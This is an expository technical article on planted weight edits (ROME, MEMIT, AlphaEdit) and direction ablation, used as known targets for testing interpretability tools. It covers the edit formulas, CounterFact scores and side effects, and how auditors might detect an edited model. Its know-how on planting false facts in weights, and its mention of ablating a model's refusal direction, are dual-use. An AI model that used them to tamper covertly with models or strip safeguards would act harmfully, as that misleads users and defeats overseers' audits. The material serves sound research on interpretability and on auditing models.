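# Planted Weight Edits as Tests of Interpretability: ROME, MEMIT and Direction Ablation

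## Facts in a transformer, and why researchers plant them

A planted weight edit is a deliberate change to a language model's weights (the numbers set by training), computed so that the model gives a chosen new answer. The best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a single matrix. After one such edit, a model that used to answer that the Space Needle is in Seattle answers that it is in Paris. MEMIT edits many facts at once. Direction ablation, a related technique, changes many matrices to remove a behavior. Researchers developed these methods partly to study how models store what they have learned and partly to change it. Because the person who plants an edit knows exactly what changed, an edited model can also be used to test interpretability tools, which researchers use to find out what a neural network has learned and how it computes its outputs.

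### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model used in many editing experiments, splits "The Space Needle" into four tokens: "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The model turns each token into a vector (its embedding) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 28 in GPT-J and 48 in the older and smaller GPT-2 XL.

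Each layer has two components. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "le" can draw on "Space" but not the other way round. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on each token's vector separately. Both components add their output to the vector that was already there:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what attention adds and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what the MLP adds. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

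The MLP itself consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma\left(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)}\right)\right)$$

The function $\gamma$ rescales the incoming vector. $W_{fc}$ expands it, typically to four times as many entries, and $\sigma$ acts on each entry of the result. These entries are the MLP's neurons. The output matrix $W_{proj}$, which ROME edits, maps the vector back to its original dimension.

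### The output matrix as a memory

MLPs hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each MLP neuron works as one memory cell. Its weights in the first matrix are a key, which responds to some pattern in the text, and its weights in the second matrix are a value, which the MLP adds to the residual stream in proportion to the response. To test this, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students look for patterns in the 25 training passages that activated each key most. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were often shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", and in the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. A typical input activated hundreds of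 cells per layer.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, kept the words "key" and "value" but changed what they refer to. The key is the whole vector $k$ of neuron activations that enters the output matrix, and the value is the whole vector that comes out, $v = W_{proj}k$. On this view, the matrix is a linear associative memory. Given many keys as the columns of $K$ and the matching values as the columns of $V$, a suitable $W$ satisfies $WK \approx V$, so one matrix can store many pairs with some error. A fact therefore need not belong to any particular neuron. From here on, "key" and "value" mean these whole vectors, taken at the last token of the subject's name.

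In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object $(s, r, o)$, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). A prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has the fact if it predicts the object. This notion of knowledge is narrow. Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical beliefs, and they note that the associations run in only one direction. Changing the model's answers to both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" therefore requires two edits.

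### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues devised causal tracing to find which internal states matter for a fact. It uses three kinds of run through the model. The numbers below come from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which traced the Space Needle fact in GPT-J.

1. Clean run. The researcher gives the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and saves every internal state. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
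2. Noised run. The researcher adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Restored run. The researcher repeats the noised run, but at one token $t$ and one layer $\ell$ overwrites the damaged state with the state $v_{(t,\ell)}$ from the clean run. The remaining layers compute as usual, and the researcher reads off the probability again.

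Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects:

$$\text{Tracing effect}(t,\ell) = p(o \mid s_{noise}, r, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(o \mid s_{noise}, r)$$

Hase and colleagues divide this increase in probability by the total drop from the clean run to the noised run. The resulting fractional effect is 0 if restoring the state did nothing and 1 if it brought the answer back completely. For the Space Needle the drop is 0.922, so a state that raised the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.462 would have a fractional effect of 0.5.

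The grid depends on how strong the noise is and how many layers are restored at once. The noise has to be strong (Meng and colleagues used three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings), because much weaker noise barely changes the answer and leaves little to restore. Restoring the output of a single MLP usually has almost no effect, so researchers restore a window of neighboring layers together, ten in Meng and colleagues' work and five by default in Hase and colleagues'. A peak at layer 17 in an MLP trace therefore represents a band of layers centered there.

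Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at layer 15 and the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Near that location, MLP outputs accounted for 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. The last layers also had a strong effect at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model's prediction comes from there. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies them to the end of the prompt. Some facts didn't fit the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" hardly mattered.

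Causal tracing is still in use, and *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) lists it among the tools for locating information in a model. But it measures activations on one prompt. A large effect means that a state carries enough information to restore the answer. Inferring from this that the weights next to that state store the fact is less safe than it looks, because Hase and colleagues found tracing effects almost useless for predicting which layer to edit.

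### CounterFact and the edit scores

Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, the dataset used in most of these experiments. Each of its 21,919 records specifies one false fact to plant, such as that the headquarters of Gazi University is in Glasgow rather than Ankara. A record contains the prompt for the edit, two paraphrases (such as "Gazi University is headquartered in"), and ten neighborhood prompts, which test whether the edit has spread to other subjects for which the original answer is true. One such subject is the Turkish Red Crescent, which is also headquartered in Ankara. An older benchmark, zsRE, tests for side effects with randomly chosen facts. Meng and colleagues found it a poor measure of damage because an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects.

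Their main scores count wins. An edit succeeds if the new object ends up more probable than the old one, by whatever margin. That makes for an awkward baseline: GPT-2 XL with no edit at all already "succeeds" on 22.2% of the records, because it had the facts wrong to begin with. Meng and colleagues also report magnitudes, meaning the average gap between the two objects' probabilities after the edit. Hase and colleagues replaced these magnitudes with normalized scores that run from 0 to 1, which makes different facts easier to compare. If $p$ is the probability of the new object before the edit and $p^*$ its probability afterwards, then

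$$\text{Rewrite score} = \frac{p^* - p}{1 - p}$$

This is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved. The paraphrase score is the same quantity averaged over the reworded prompts. These always keep the subject's exact wording, so a high paraphrase score does not show that the edit would survive a description of Gazi University that leaves out its name. For the neighborhood score, let $q$ and $q^*$ be the probabilities of the new object on a prompt about a neighbor:

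$$\text{Neighborhood score} = 1 - \frac{|q^* - q|}{0.5 + |q - 0.5|}$$

The denominator is the largest change possible from the starting point $q$. Suppose the edit raised the probability of "Glasgow" from 0.01 to 0.34 on the Red Crescent prompt. The actual change was 0.33 and the largest possible change was 0.99, so the score is about 0.67. A score of 1 means the neighbor's probability did not change.

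### Why interpretability tools need a known answer

Researchers can easily produce an explanation of a neural network that looks right but is wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, gives several examples. People often find a plausible theme in the passages that most activate a direction in a model, even when the direction is arbitrary. Annotators gave the same direction in the language model BERT very different meanings depending on which dataset the passages came from. Some methods for attributing an output to parts of the input give results that do not depend on the model. Among other checks, the review recommends running a tool on a network whose correct explanation is already known.

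When a model learns a fact in ordinary training, such as the location of the Space Needle, nobody has a record of which weights came to hold it, or when, because training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of steps. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using a trusted localization method to supply the correct answer is circular, because the test then measures whether two methods agree, and both may be wrong. Human judgment is not always a reliable substitute. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), the reference explanations that researchers use to grade automated tools can be subjective or incomplete.

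Researchers can create the known answer themselves. One option is to build a toy network whose weights implement a program that someone wrote. This gives a complete explanation, but of a system quite unlike a real language model. Another is to plant a target, which is a fact or behavior that researchers deliberately put into an ordinary model so they can check a tool's findings against it. Planting methods differ in what the researchers control. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained decision rules into 720 copies of a small model. They know each rule exactly, but training determined how the model carries it out. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) picked a random set of MLP weights and trained only those weights until the model had memorized a new sentence.

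Researchers know the most about a planted change when they make it with a computed edit like ROME's. They know the exact wording of the fact and can inspect the update matrix $\Delta W$ (edited weights minus original weights). They also know when the change was made, so they have a copy of the model from just before the edit that is otherwise identical. ROME takes about two seconds per fact on GPT-2 XL with a single graphics processor, so running a tool on thousands of edits is practical.

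Planted targets lack realism. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on implanted behaviors can vary greatly with how the model was trained, and that nobody knows whether tools that are useful on these behaviors are also useful on ones that arose naturally. Zhong and colleagues accept the lack of realism but argue that failures are still informative, because a tool that cannot handle a simple planted rule is unlikely to handle a real audit. This seems right if the planted case is easier, which is not obvious for computed edits. An edit may override the old fact without removing it, leaving the model with a conflict that ordinary training might never produce.

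### Three questions about an edited model

A researcher can also know what changed without knowing everything about the result. If someone uses ROME to edit the output matrix of layer 6 in a copy of GPT-J so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, a researcher might want a tool to answer any of three questions about the edited copy.

- Which weights changed?
- Which parts of the model now produce the answer "Paris"?
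- Has anyone changed this model at all?

Researchers who plant an edit know exactly which weights changed and by how much. Anyone who also has the original model can find these changes by subtracting one set of weights from the other, so the edit is a real test of an interpretability tool only when the tool is given the edited model alone.

A tool's answer to the question of what produces "Paris" is harder to check, because almost all of the components involved are original. The layers below the edit still build the key for the Space Needle, the edited matrix returns a new value, and components above it turn that value into a prediction at the end of the prompt. A tool that points to an attention component in layer 15 has missed the changed weights but may have correctly found a part that the answer depends on. Knowing $\Delta W$ is not enough to check this, so the researcher needs further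 interventions on the edited model. Inferring where the model originally kept a behavior from an edit that works is just as risky. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that, in their example, edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. They concluded that a successful edit gives little or no evidence that its location encodes the behavior.

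Detecting whether anyone has changed a model needs a different kind of experiment. An auditor who receives an unfamiliar model does not know that it has been edited, or that the Space Needle is the subject to ask about. The test set therefore has to include unedited facts or unedited models, so that false alarms count against the tool. A tool could also pass without locating the edit, for instance by detecting unusual confidence in the model's edited answers.

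## What the formulas for factual edits fix in advance

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are locate-then-edit methods, in which a researcher picks weights that seem to hold a fact and then computes a change to them. All three change only the output matrices of MLPs. Each has an explicit formula for its update matrix, so we can derive much of what an interpretability tool might report about an edit before running any experiment.

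### ROME step by step

To make a factual edit, such as moving the Space Needle to Paris, the researcher first chooses a layer, and uses the same layer for every fact. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18, near the center of the MLPs' average tracing effect. In GPT-J the default is layer 5. They didn't search for a separate layer for each fact because they conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

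The next step is to compute the subject's key $k$. The key varies somewhat with the words before the subject, so Meng and colleagues averaged it over twenty short openings that the model had generated. This calculation doesn't use the relation. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the relation can't affect the key, because it comes after the subject and attention only carries information forward. Even when the relation comes first, it has little effect. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) put ten famous names into ten sentence templates, most of which stated the relation before the name. At the first edited layer of a Llama 3 model, the activations for a given name were very similar across all ten templates.

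An edit about the Space Needle's location therefore changes the matrix's output for the Space Needle in every prompt, including prompts about its height or its architect. Only a careful choice of the new value can keep those other answers unchanged.

ROME finds that value, $v^*$, without changing any weights. It overwrites the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$, runs the remaining layers as usual, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimize

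$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

$P_z$ stands for the model's predictions with $z$ in place, and $P$ for its original predictions. The first term is small when the model predicts the new object $o^*$ ("Paris") after the prompt $p$, whichever random opening $x_j$ comes before it. The second term penalizes any change from the original predictions after a prompt $p'$ of the form "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

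This protection is only partial. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to output Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*. In one sample, the edited model described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. The researchers call this kind of side effect essence drift.

What remains is to find a matrix that returns $v^*$ for $k$ and otherwise changes as little as possible. Suppose the original matrix $W$ stores earlier keys $K$ and values $V$ with the smallest possible squared error. Then it satisfies the normal equations

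$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

ROME minimizes the same error, $\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2$, over new matrices $\hat{W}$ that satisfy $\hat{W}k = v^*$. Attaching a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ to this constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k^T$$

Subtract the first equation from the second and write $C = KK^T$. Most terms cancel, leaving $\Delta W\,C = \Lambda k^T$, or $\Delta W = \Lambda k^T C^{-1}$. The constraint also requires $\Delta W\,k = v^* - Wk$, which determines $\Lambda$. The result is

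$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^T C^{-1}}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

The column vector $v^* - Wk$ is the residual, the difference between the value the researcher wants and the value the matrix returns now. The row vector $k^T C^{-1}$ determines how strongly each input triggers the addition of that residual. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that $k$ itself triggers exactly one full residual. Any other key $x$ triggers some multiple of it:

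$$\Delta W\,x = \frac{k^T C^{-1} x}{k^T C^{-1} k}\,(v^* - Wk)$$

Every output that the edit changes therefore moves along the same line. The edit is most likely to disturb the outputs for keys that resemble the edited subject's key, as the keys of CounterFact's neighborhood subjects tend to.

Nobody has a list of the keys that a pretrained matrix stores, so $C$ has to be estimated. Meng and colleagues computed it from 100,000 keys, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles and taken from all kinds of tokens, not only names. $C$ is large in directions where ordinary text produces large keys, so its inverse shrinks the update in those directions. The overall scale of $C$ cancels between numerator and denominator, so it doesn't affect the update.

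The formula does not need the assumption that $W$ is optimal, which sounds strong because training never solves this least-squares problem directly. Whatever $W$ is, this $\Delta W$ also changes the matrix's current outputs on $K$ the least among all updates that make the matrix return $v^*$ for $k$.

### A two-by-two example

Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let $C$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, which would result from the stored keys $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The researcher wants the edited matrix to return $v^* = (3,1)$ for the key $k = (1,1)$.

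- At present $Wk = (1,1)$, so the residual is $(2,0)$.
- The row vector $k^T C^{-1}$ is $(0.25, 1)$.
- The denominator $k^T C^{-1} k$ is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$.

$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 1.6\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 1.6\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix maps $(1,1)$ to $(1.4 + 1.6,\ 1) = (3,1)$, as required. For the key $(4,-1)$ the change is $0.4 \times 4 - 1.6 = 0$, so the edit does not change that key's value. It does change the value for the key $(0,1)$, from $(0,1)$ to $(1.6,1)$.

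The edit leaves the value of a key $x$ unchanged only if $k^T C^{-1} x = 0$, which holds for $(4,-1)$. The key $(1,-1)$ does not meet this condition, so its value shifts by $-1.2$ even though it is at right angles to $k$.

Without $C$, the update would be $\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$, which also sends $k$ to $v^*$. This update shifts the value of the stored key $(2,0)$ by 2 and that of $(0,1)$ by 1, so the squared shifts sum to 5. ROME's update shifts them by 0.8 and 1.6, so the squared shifts sum to 3.2. Including $C$ therefore reduces the total disturbance but shifts the value of $(0,1)$ more. Similarly, in a real model, an edit with little effect on ordinary text may still have a large effect on some unusual key.

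### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME's constraint covers one fact. To insert thousands at once, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced the constraint with a second sum of squared errors:

$$\min_{\hat{W}}\ \|\hat{W}K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

$K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the old keys and values, and $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new ones, with one column per fact. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, which is to preserve old associations while memorizing new ones. ROME imposes the new association as an equation, and MEMIT only penalizes the error. Subtracting the normal equations as before, with $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the residuals, gives

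$$\Delta W = R K_1^T \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^T\right)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$$

The scale of $C_0$ no longer cancels, so the researcher has to choose $\lambda$, the weight on old keys. For GPT-J, $\lambda$ is 15,000. When Meng and colleagues raised it, neighboring facts and fluency suffered less, but fewer edits succeeded.

For a single new fact in a single matrix, MEMIT's formula reduces to ROME's update multiplied by $q/(1+q)$, where $q = k^T C_0^{-1} k$. In the two-by-two example, if $C_0$ is the same diagonal matrix as before, $q$ is 1.25 and the factor is 5/9. The edited matrix then maps the key $(1,1)$ to about $(2.11, 1)$, short of the target $(3,1)$, and the value of $(0,1)$ shifts by 0.89 instead of the 1.6 under ROME. The experiments show a similar tradeoff. With only a few facts to insert, ROME's edits generalized to paraphrases better than MEMIT's but did slightly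 more damage to neighboring facts. Meng and colleagues think ROME's hard constraint is the likely reason.

MEMIT also spreads the edit across several matrices. In GPT-J these are the MLP output matrices of layers 3 to 8. Meng and colleagues chose this range using a variant of causal tracing. They found that restoring a clean state in these layers helped recover the correct answer much less when they kept the MLPs frozen in their noised condition.

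1. For each fact, find a vector $z$ that makes the model predict the new object when it replaces the whole residual-stream state $h$ at the subject's last token after layer 8. MEMIT optimizes $z$ by gradient descent, much as ROME optimizes $v^*$.
2. At layer 3, compute the keys and set each fact's residual to one-sixth of the gap $z - h$. Update the output matrix with the batch formula.
3. Run the edited model again and measure the remaining gap. Assign one-fifth of it to layer 4, one-quarter of what is left after that to layer 5, and so on. Layer 8 takes on whatever remains.

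If every layer made exactly its share of the change and nothing else changed, each would contribute one-sixth of the total. In practice the fit is inexact, and a change at layer 3 alters what later layers compute, so MEMIT has to recalculate the remaining change at each layer. The total change can be large. On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues allowed it to be up to three-quarters as long as the original state.

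### AlphaEdit: keeping away from protected keys

MEMIT balances new facts against old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this balance tends to favor the new facts, and that the damage accumulates over repeated edits to the same model. Its method restricts the update to directions that the protected keys do not use.

To find these directions, they collect 100,000 keys from Wikipedia facts as the columns of $K_0$ and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction in which no protected key has any component. Putting these eigenvectors side by side in a matrix $\hat{U}$ gives the projection $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^T$, which removes everything else from a vector. Since $PK_0 = 0$, an update of the form $\Delta P$ cannot change the values of protected keys:

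$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The old facts can therefore drop out of the objective. AlphaEdit minimizes the error on the new facts, plus the size of the update, plus its effect on the keys $K_p$ of facts edited in earlier rounds. The solution is

$$\Delta W = R K_1^T P\left(K_pK_p^T P + K_1K_1^T P + I\right)^{-1}$$

If this is applied strictly to the two-by-two example, no edit is possible, because the stored keys $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ use both available directions and $P$ is zero. If only $(2,0)$ needs protection, $P$ keeps the second coordinate and deletes the first, and the update is $\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$. The value for $(2,0)$ does not change. The value for $(1,1)$ becomes $(2,1)$, halfway to its target, because the update's size is penalized.

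Real models are closer to the first case. One hundred thousand keys in a space of far fewer dimensions will normally have at least a small component in every direction between them, so Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. The protection is therefore approximate even for the sampled keys, and it isn't guaranteed for a key unlike any in the sample.

### Matrices, rank and side effects

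The last two rows of the table come from one experiment, in which Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in successive rounds. The first of these rows shows how often the model gives the new object a higher probability than the true one on the edit prompt, and the second shows how often it gives the true object the higher probability on the neighborhood prompts. Unedited GPT-J scores 16.2% on the first measure and 83.1% on the second.

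| | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices changed in GPT-J | 1 (layer 5 by default) | 6 (layers 3–8) | 6 (layers 3–8) |
| Rank of each update matrix | 1 per edit | up to the number of facts in the batch | up to the number of facts in the batch |
| Fit to the new value | exact | least squares | least squares, within the projection |
| Edit success after 2,000 edits | 57.5% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
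| Neighborhood success after 2,000 edits | 52.1% | 63.6% | 75.5% |

The rank follows from the formulas. Sun and colleagues rewrite MEMIT's update as

$$\Delta W = R\left(I + K_1^T C_0^{-1} K_1\right)^{-1} K_1^T C_0^{-1}$$

Each fact contributes one column to $R$ and one row to $K_1^T$, so a batch of 100 facts normally produces an update of rank 100 in every edited matrix. Two facts about the same subject are an exception, because they have nearly the same key and a matrix cannot return two different values for one key. The rewritten formula also shows that the rows of $\Delta W\,C_0$ are combinations of the edited keys. Sun and colleagues used this property to identify the edited subjects.

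Side effects depend heavily on how many edits the model has received. Meng and colleagues found that a single ROME edit to GPT-J lowered neighborhood success only slightly, from 83.0% to 78.9%. But ROME's $C$ is a fixed estimate from Wikipedia text, and the formula does not protect the keys of earlier edits. In the MEMIT experiments on GPT-J, ROME did well up to 10 edits and was deteriorating by 32. At 10,000 edits, its edit, paraphrase and neighborhood success were all near 50%, about chance level.

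MEMIT inserted the same 10,000 facts in one batch with 98.9% edit success and 73.7% neighborhood success. That neighborhood score is higher than the 63.6% in the table, even though the table's figure is for only a fifth as many facts, so the number of rounds evidently matters as well as the number of facts. Consistent with this, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that neighborhood scores fell continuously when MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time, though the model forgot just over a third as many of its earlier edits as it did with ROME.

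AlphaEdit's advantage in the table held up when Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the GPT-J experiment and got 99.8% edit success and 75.7% neighborhood success. The neighborhood score is still well below the unedited model's, so the projection does not fully protect CounterFact's neighbors. They also found that text generated after editing was often incoherent, and could not determine whether the edits or the published code caused this. When they continued to 5,000 edits, edit success fell to about 50% on all four models they tested. On GPT-J it was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits. They could not explain this recovery, which may be an artifact of the evaluation.

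These results favor making only one edit per copy of the model when testing interpretability tools. A tool that flags a copy with thousands of edits may be responding to general damage rather than to any planted fact.

### What "localized by construction" means

An edit is localized by construction if its location follows from the method that produced it. With its default settings, ROME makes a rank-one update to the layer 5 output matrix of GPT-J whether the fact concerns the Space Needle, Gazi University or a person absent from the model's training data. The method determines which matrix changes, the rank of the change and the key it addresses. All three would be the same even if the hypothesis behind ROME, that middle MLPs store facts, were false.

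The formulas for factual edits fix some of the edits' properties in advance. This makes the edits good planted targets, but it also means we learn nothing new by finding those properties. For example, a study that found a thousand ROME edits all concentrated in a single direction of a single middle layer would only have recovered ROME's settings.

The formula works on any matrix, because any linear map can be treated as an associative memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), for example, describes ROME edits to several different matrices in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Experiments are still needed to tell whether an edit changes the model's answer.

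### What the formulas leave open

If the edit makes GPT-J place the Space Needle in Paris, that does not show that layer 5 used to hold "Seattle". The original weights enter ROME's formula only through $Wk$, the value that the matrix currently returns. The identity matrix in the two-by-two example held no facts, and the edit to it still succeeded perfectly.

A successful edit has at least two possible explanations. The layer 5 MLP may have supplied the information that led to "Seattle", and the update replaced it. Or that information may have come mostly from other layers and still be there, with $v^*$ pushing the residual stream toward "Paris" strongly enough to outweigh it. Gradient descent can find a suitable $v^*$ in either case, and the edit scores could look the same. On GPT-J, changing one matrix and spreading the change over six both achieve about 99% edit success on CounterFact,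 so edit success can't be used to determine how widely the original fact was spread through the model.

Location does affect how well an edit works. Meng and colleagues found that MEMIT did considerably worse when they applied it to late MLPs or to attention, and they take this to confirm the importance of their causal analysis. But edits to late MLPs may do worse because attention has already carried most of the subject's information to the end of the prompt. A new value would then arrive too late to be used, wherever the model stored the original fact.

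The formulas also don't specify what happens above the edit. ROME finds $v^*$ by running all the remaining layers and keeping a vector that makes them produce "Paris". The formula has no term for those layers, whose behavior may change even though their weights do not. Attention in the higher layers may well copy the result to the end of the prompt, as Meng and colleagues inferred from causal tracing, but the formula would be the same if the information took another route.

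One sample shows how much the unedited weights can contribute. After a ROME edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. The edit didn't mention the loch. Some other part of the model linked it to Scotland, and the update matrix doesn't show which part.

The guarantee that $k$ returns $v^*$ applies only to the output of the edited matrix. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit reached only 45% edit success on Google's Gemma-2 after 2,000 edits. Gemma-2 normalizes each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and they suspect that this rescaling distorts the new value before it reaches later layers. AlphaEdit also failed on Microsoft's Phi-3, but that result is harder to interpret because the unedited model barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones in their tests.

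## Removing a direction: an edit spread over every layer

Direction ablation changes a model's behavior on every subject, whereas ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change its answers about chosen subjects. It alters every layer so that none can write in a particular direction, and it needs no key or new value.

A direction is a unit vector $r$ in the space of the residual stream, and $r^Th$ measures how far a state $h$ extends along it. If $r^Th$ is high for admiring text and low for hostile text, and later layers use it, then the model's handling of sentiment depends on $r$. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions using short template movie reviews. The simplest of their five methods takes the difference between the average state at the adjective in positive reviews and the average in negative reviews.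 The other methods, which included clustering and training a classifier, gave similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two of the five directions was at least 0.73, while the similarity for a random direction was 0.02 or less.

One way to test whether a model uses these directions is to remove them while it runs. In Pythia-2.8b, this meant replacing $h$ with $h - rr^Th$ at every token and layer. The test used real movie reviews that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the directions lowered it to 62%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

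### Stopping a matrix from writing along $r$

A researcher can build the same removal into the weights. Let $W$ be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, and replace it with

$$W' = W - rr^TW$$

The row vector $r^TW$ gives the amount that each input entry contributes along $r$. Multiplying it by the column $r$ reconstructs that part of the matrix, and the subtraction removes it. Since $r$ has length 1,

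$$r^TW' = r^TW - (r^Tr)\,r^TW = 0$$

so $W't$ has no component along $r$, whatever the input $t$. For example, take $r = (0.6, 0.8)$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\3 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad r^TW = (3,\ 4.4), \qquad rr^TW = \begin{pmatrix}1.8 & 2.64\\2.4 & 3.52\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix}-0.8 & -0.64\\0.6 & 0.48\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column of $W'$ has a component of $0.6 \times (-0.8) + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$ along $r$, and the second column also gives 0. For the input $(1,1)$, the original matrix returns $(3,7)$, which has a component of 7.4 along $r$ and 1.8 at right angles to it. The edited matrix returns $(-1.44, 1.08)$, which has the same 1.8 component but nothing along $r$. The edit removes one of two dimensions in this example, but only one of thousands in a real residual stream.

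### From one matrix to the whole model

Editing one matrix leaves all the others free to write along $r$. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, list the matrices that need the edit: the token embedding, the position embedding if the model has one, and the output matrices of attention and the MLP in every layer. Any output biases need it too. In GPT-J this comes to 57 matrices, compared with one for ROME and six for MEMIT. They also prove that the edited model computes exactly what the original would if someone removed $r$ from the stream after every step:

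1. With the embedding edited, the stream starts with no component along $r$, just as if $r$ had been removed at run time.
2. Suppose the state $x$ that reaches some component is the same in both models and has $r^Tx = 0$. The component then computes the same vector $t$ from it in both.
3. In the original model, the component adds $Wt$ and the researcher removes $r$. The result is $x + Wt - rr^T(x + Wt) = x + W't$, which is what the edited model computes.
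4. The next component therefore receives the same state in both models, and the argument repeats up to the last layer.

The proof requires the same $r$ at every layer. Tigges and colleagues found a separate direction for each layer, so this kind of edit can't reproduce their experiment exactly. An edit could stop layer 10 from writing along layer 10's direction, but the stream would still carry whatever earlier layers had written along that direction.

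The matrix's output also has to enter the stream unaltered. Gemma-2 breaks this condition because it normalizes MLP outputs, which multiplies each entry by a learned gain (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026). If the gains in the example were 2 and 1, the column $(-0.8, 0.6)$ would enter the stream as $(-1.6, 0.6)$, which has a component of $-0.48$ along $r$. So the standard formula would probably leave some of the direction in place in Gemma-2.

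### Which layer, and which direction?

Each update, $\Delta W = -r(r^TW)$, is a column times a row, so it is rank-one, like ROME's. In ROME, the row responds to one subject's key and the column carries the new answer. In direction ablation, the column is the same $r$ in all 57 matrices, up to sign, and the row is computed from each matrix's own weights. The edit takes effect whenever a matrix's output would have had a component along $r$, whatever the text is about.

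Removing a direction usually takes an ability away from the model, which may leave an interpretability tool with no mechanism to find. If an edit makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, some chain of components produces "Paris", and a tool can look for it. There may be no such chain when a model stops distinguishing good reviews from bad ones. Asking which layer changed doesn't help either, because the edit changes every layer, and a tool would be right whether it pointed to layer 3 or layer 20.

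Which layer appears to matter most can depend on the test. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) compares two common tests in a simplified mathematical model. One replaces a component's output with its output on a second input, which measures how much the output differs between the two inputs. The other deletes the component's contribution, which measures how large that contribution is on one input. The paper constructs cases in which replacing any one component's output flips the model's decision, but deleting any one component's contribution does not, because several components carry the same information.

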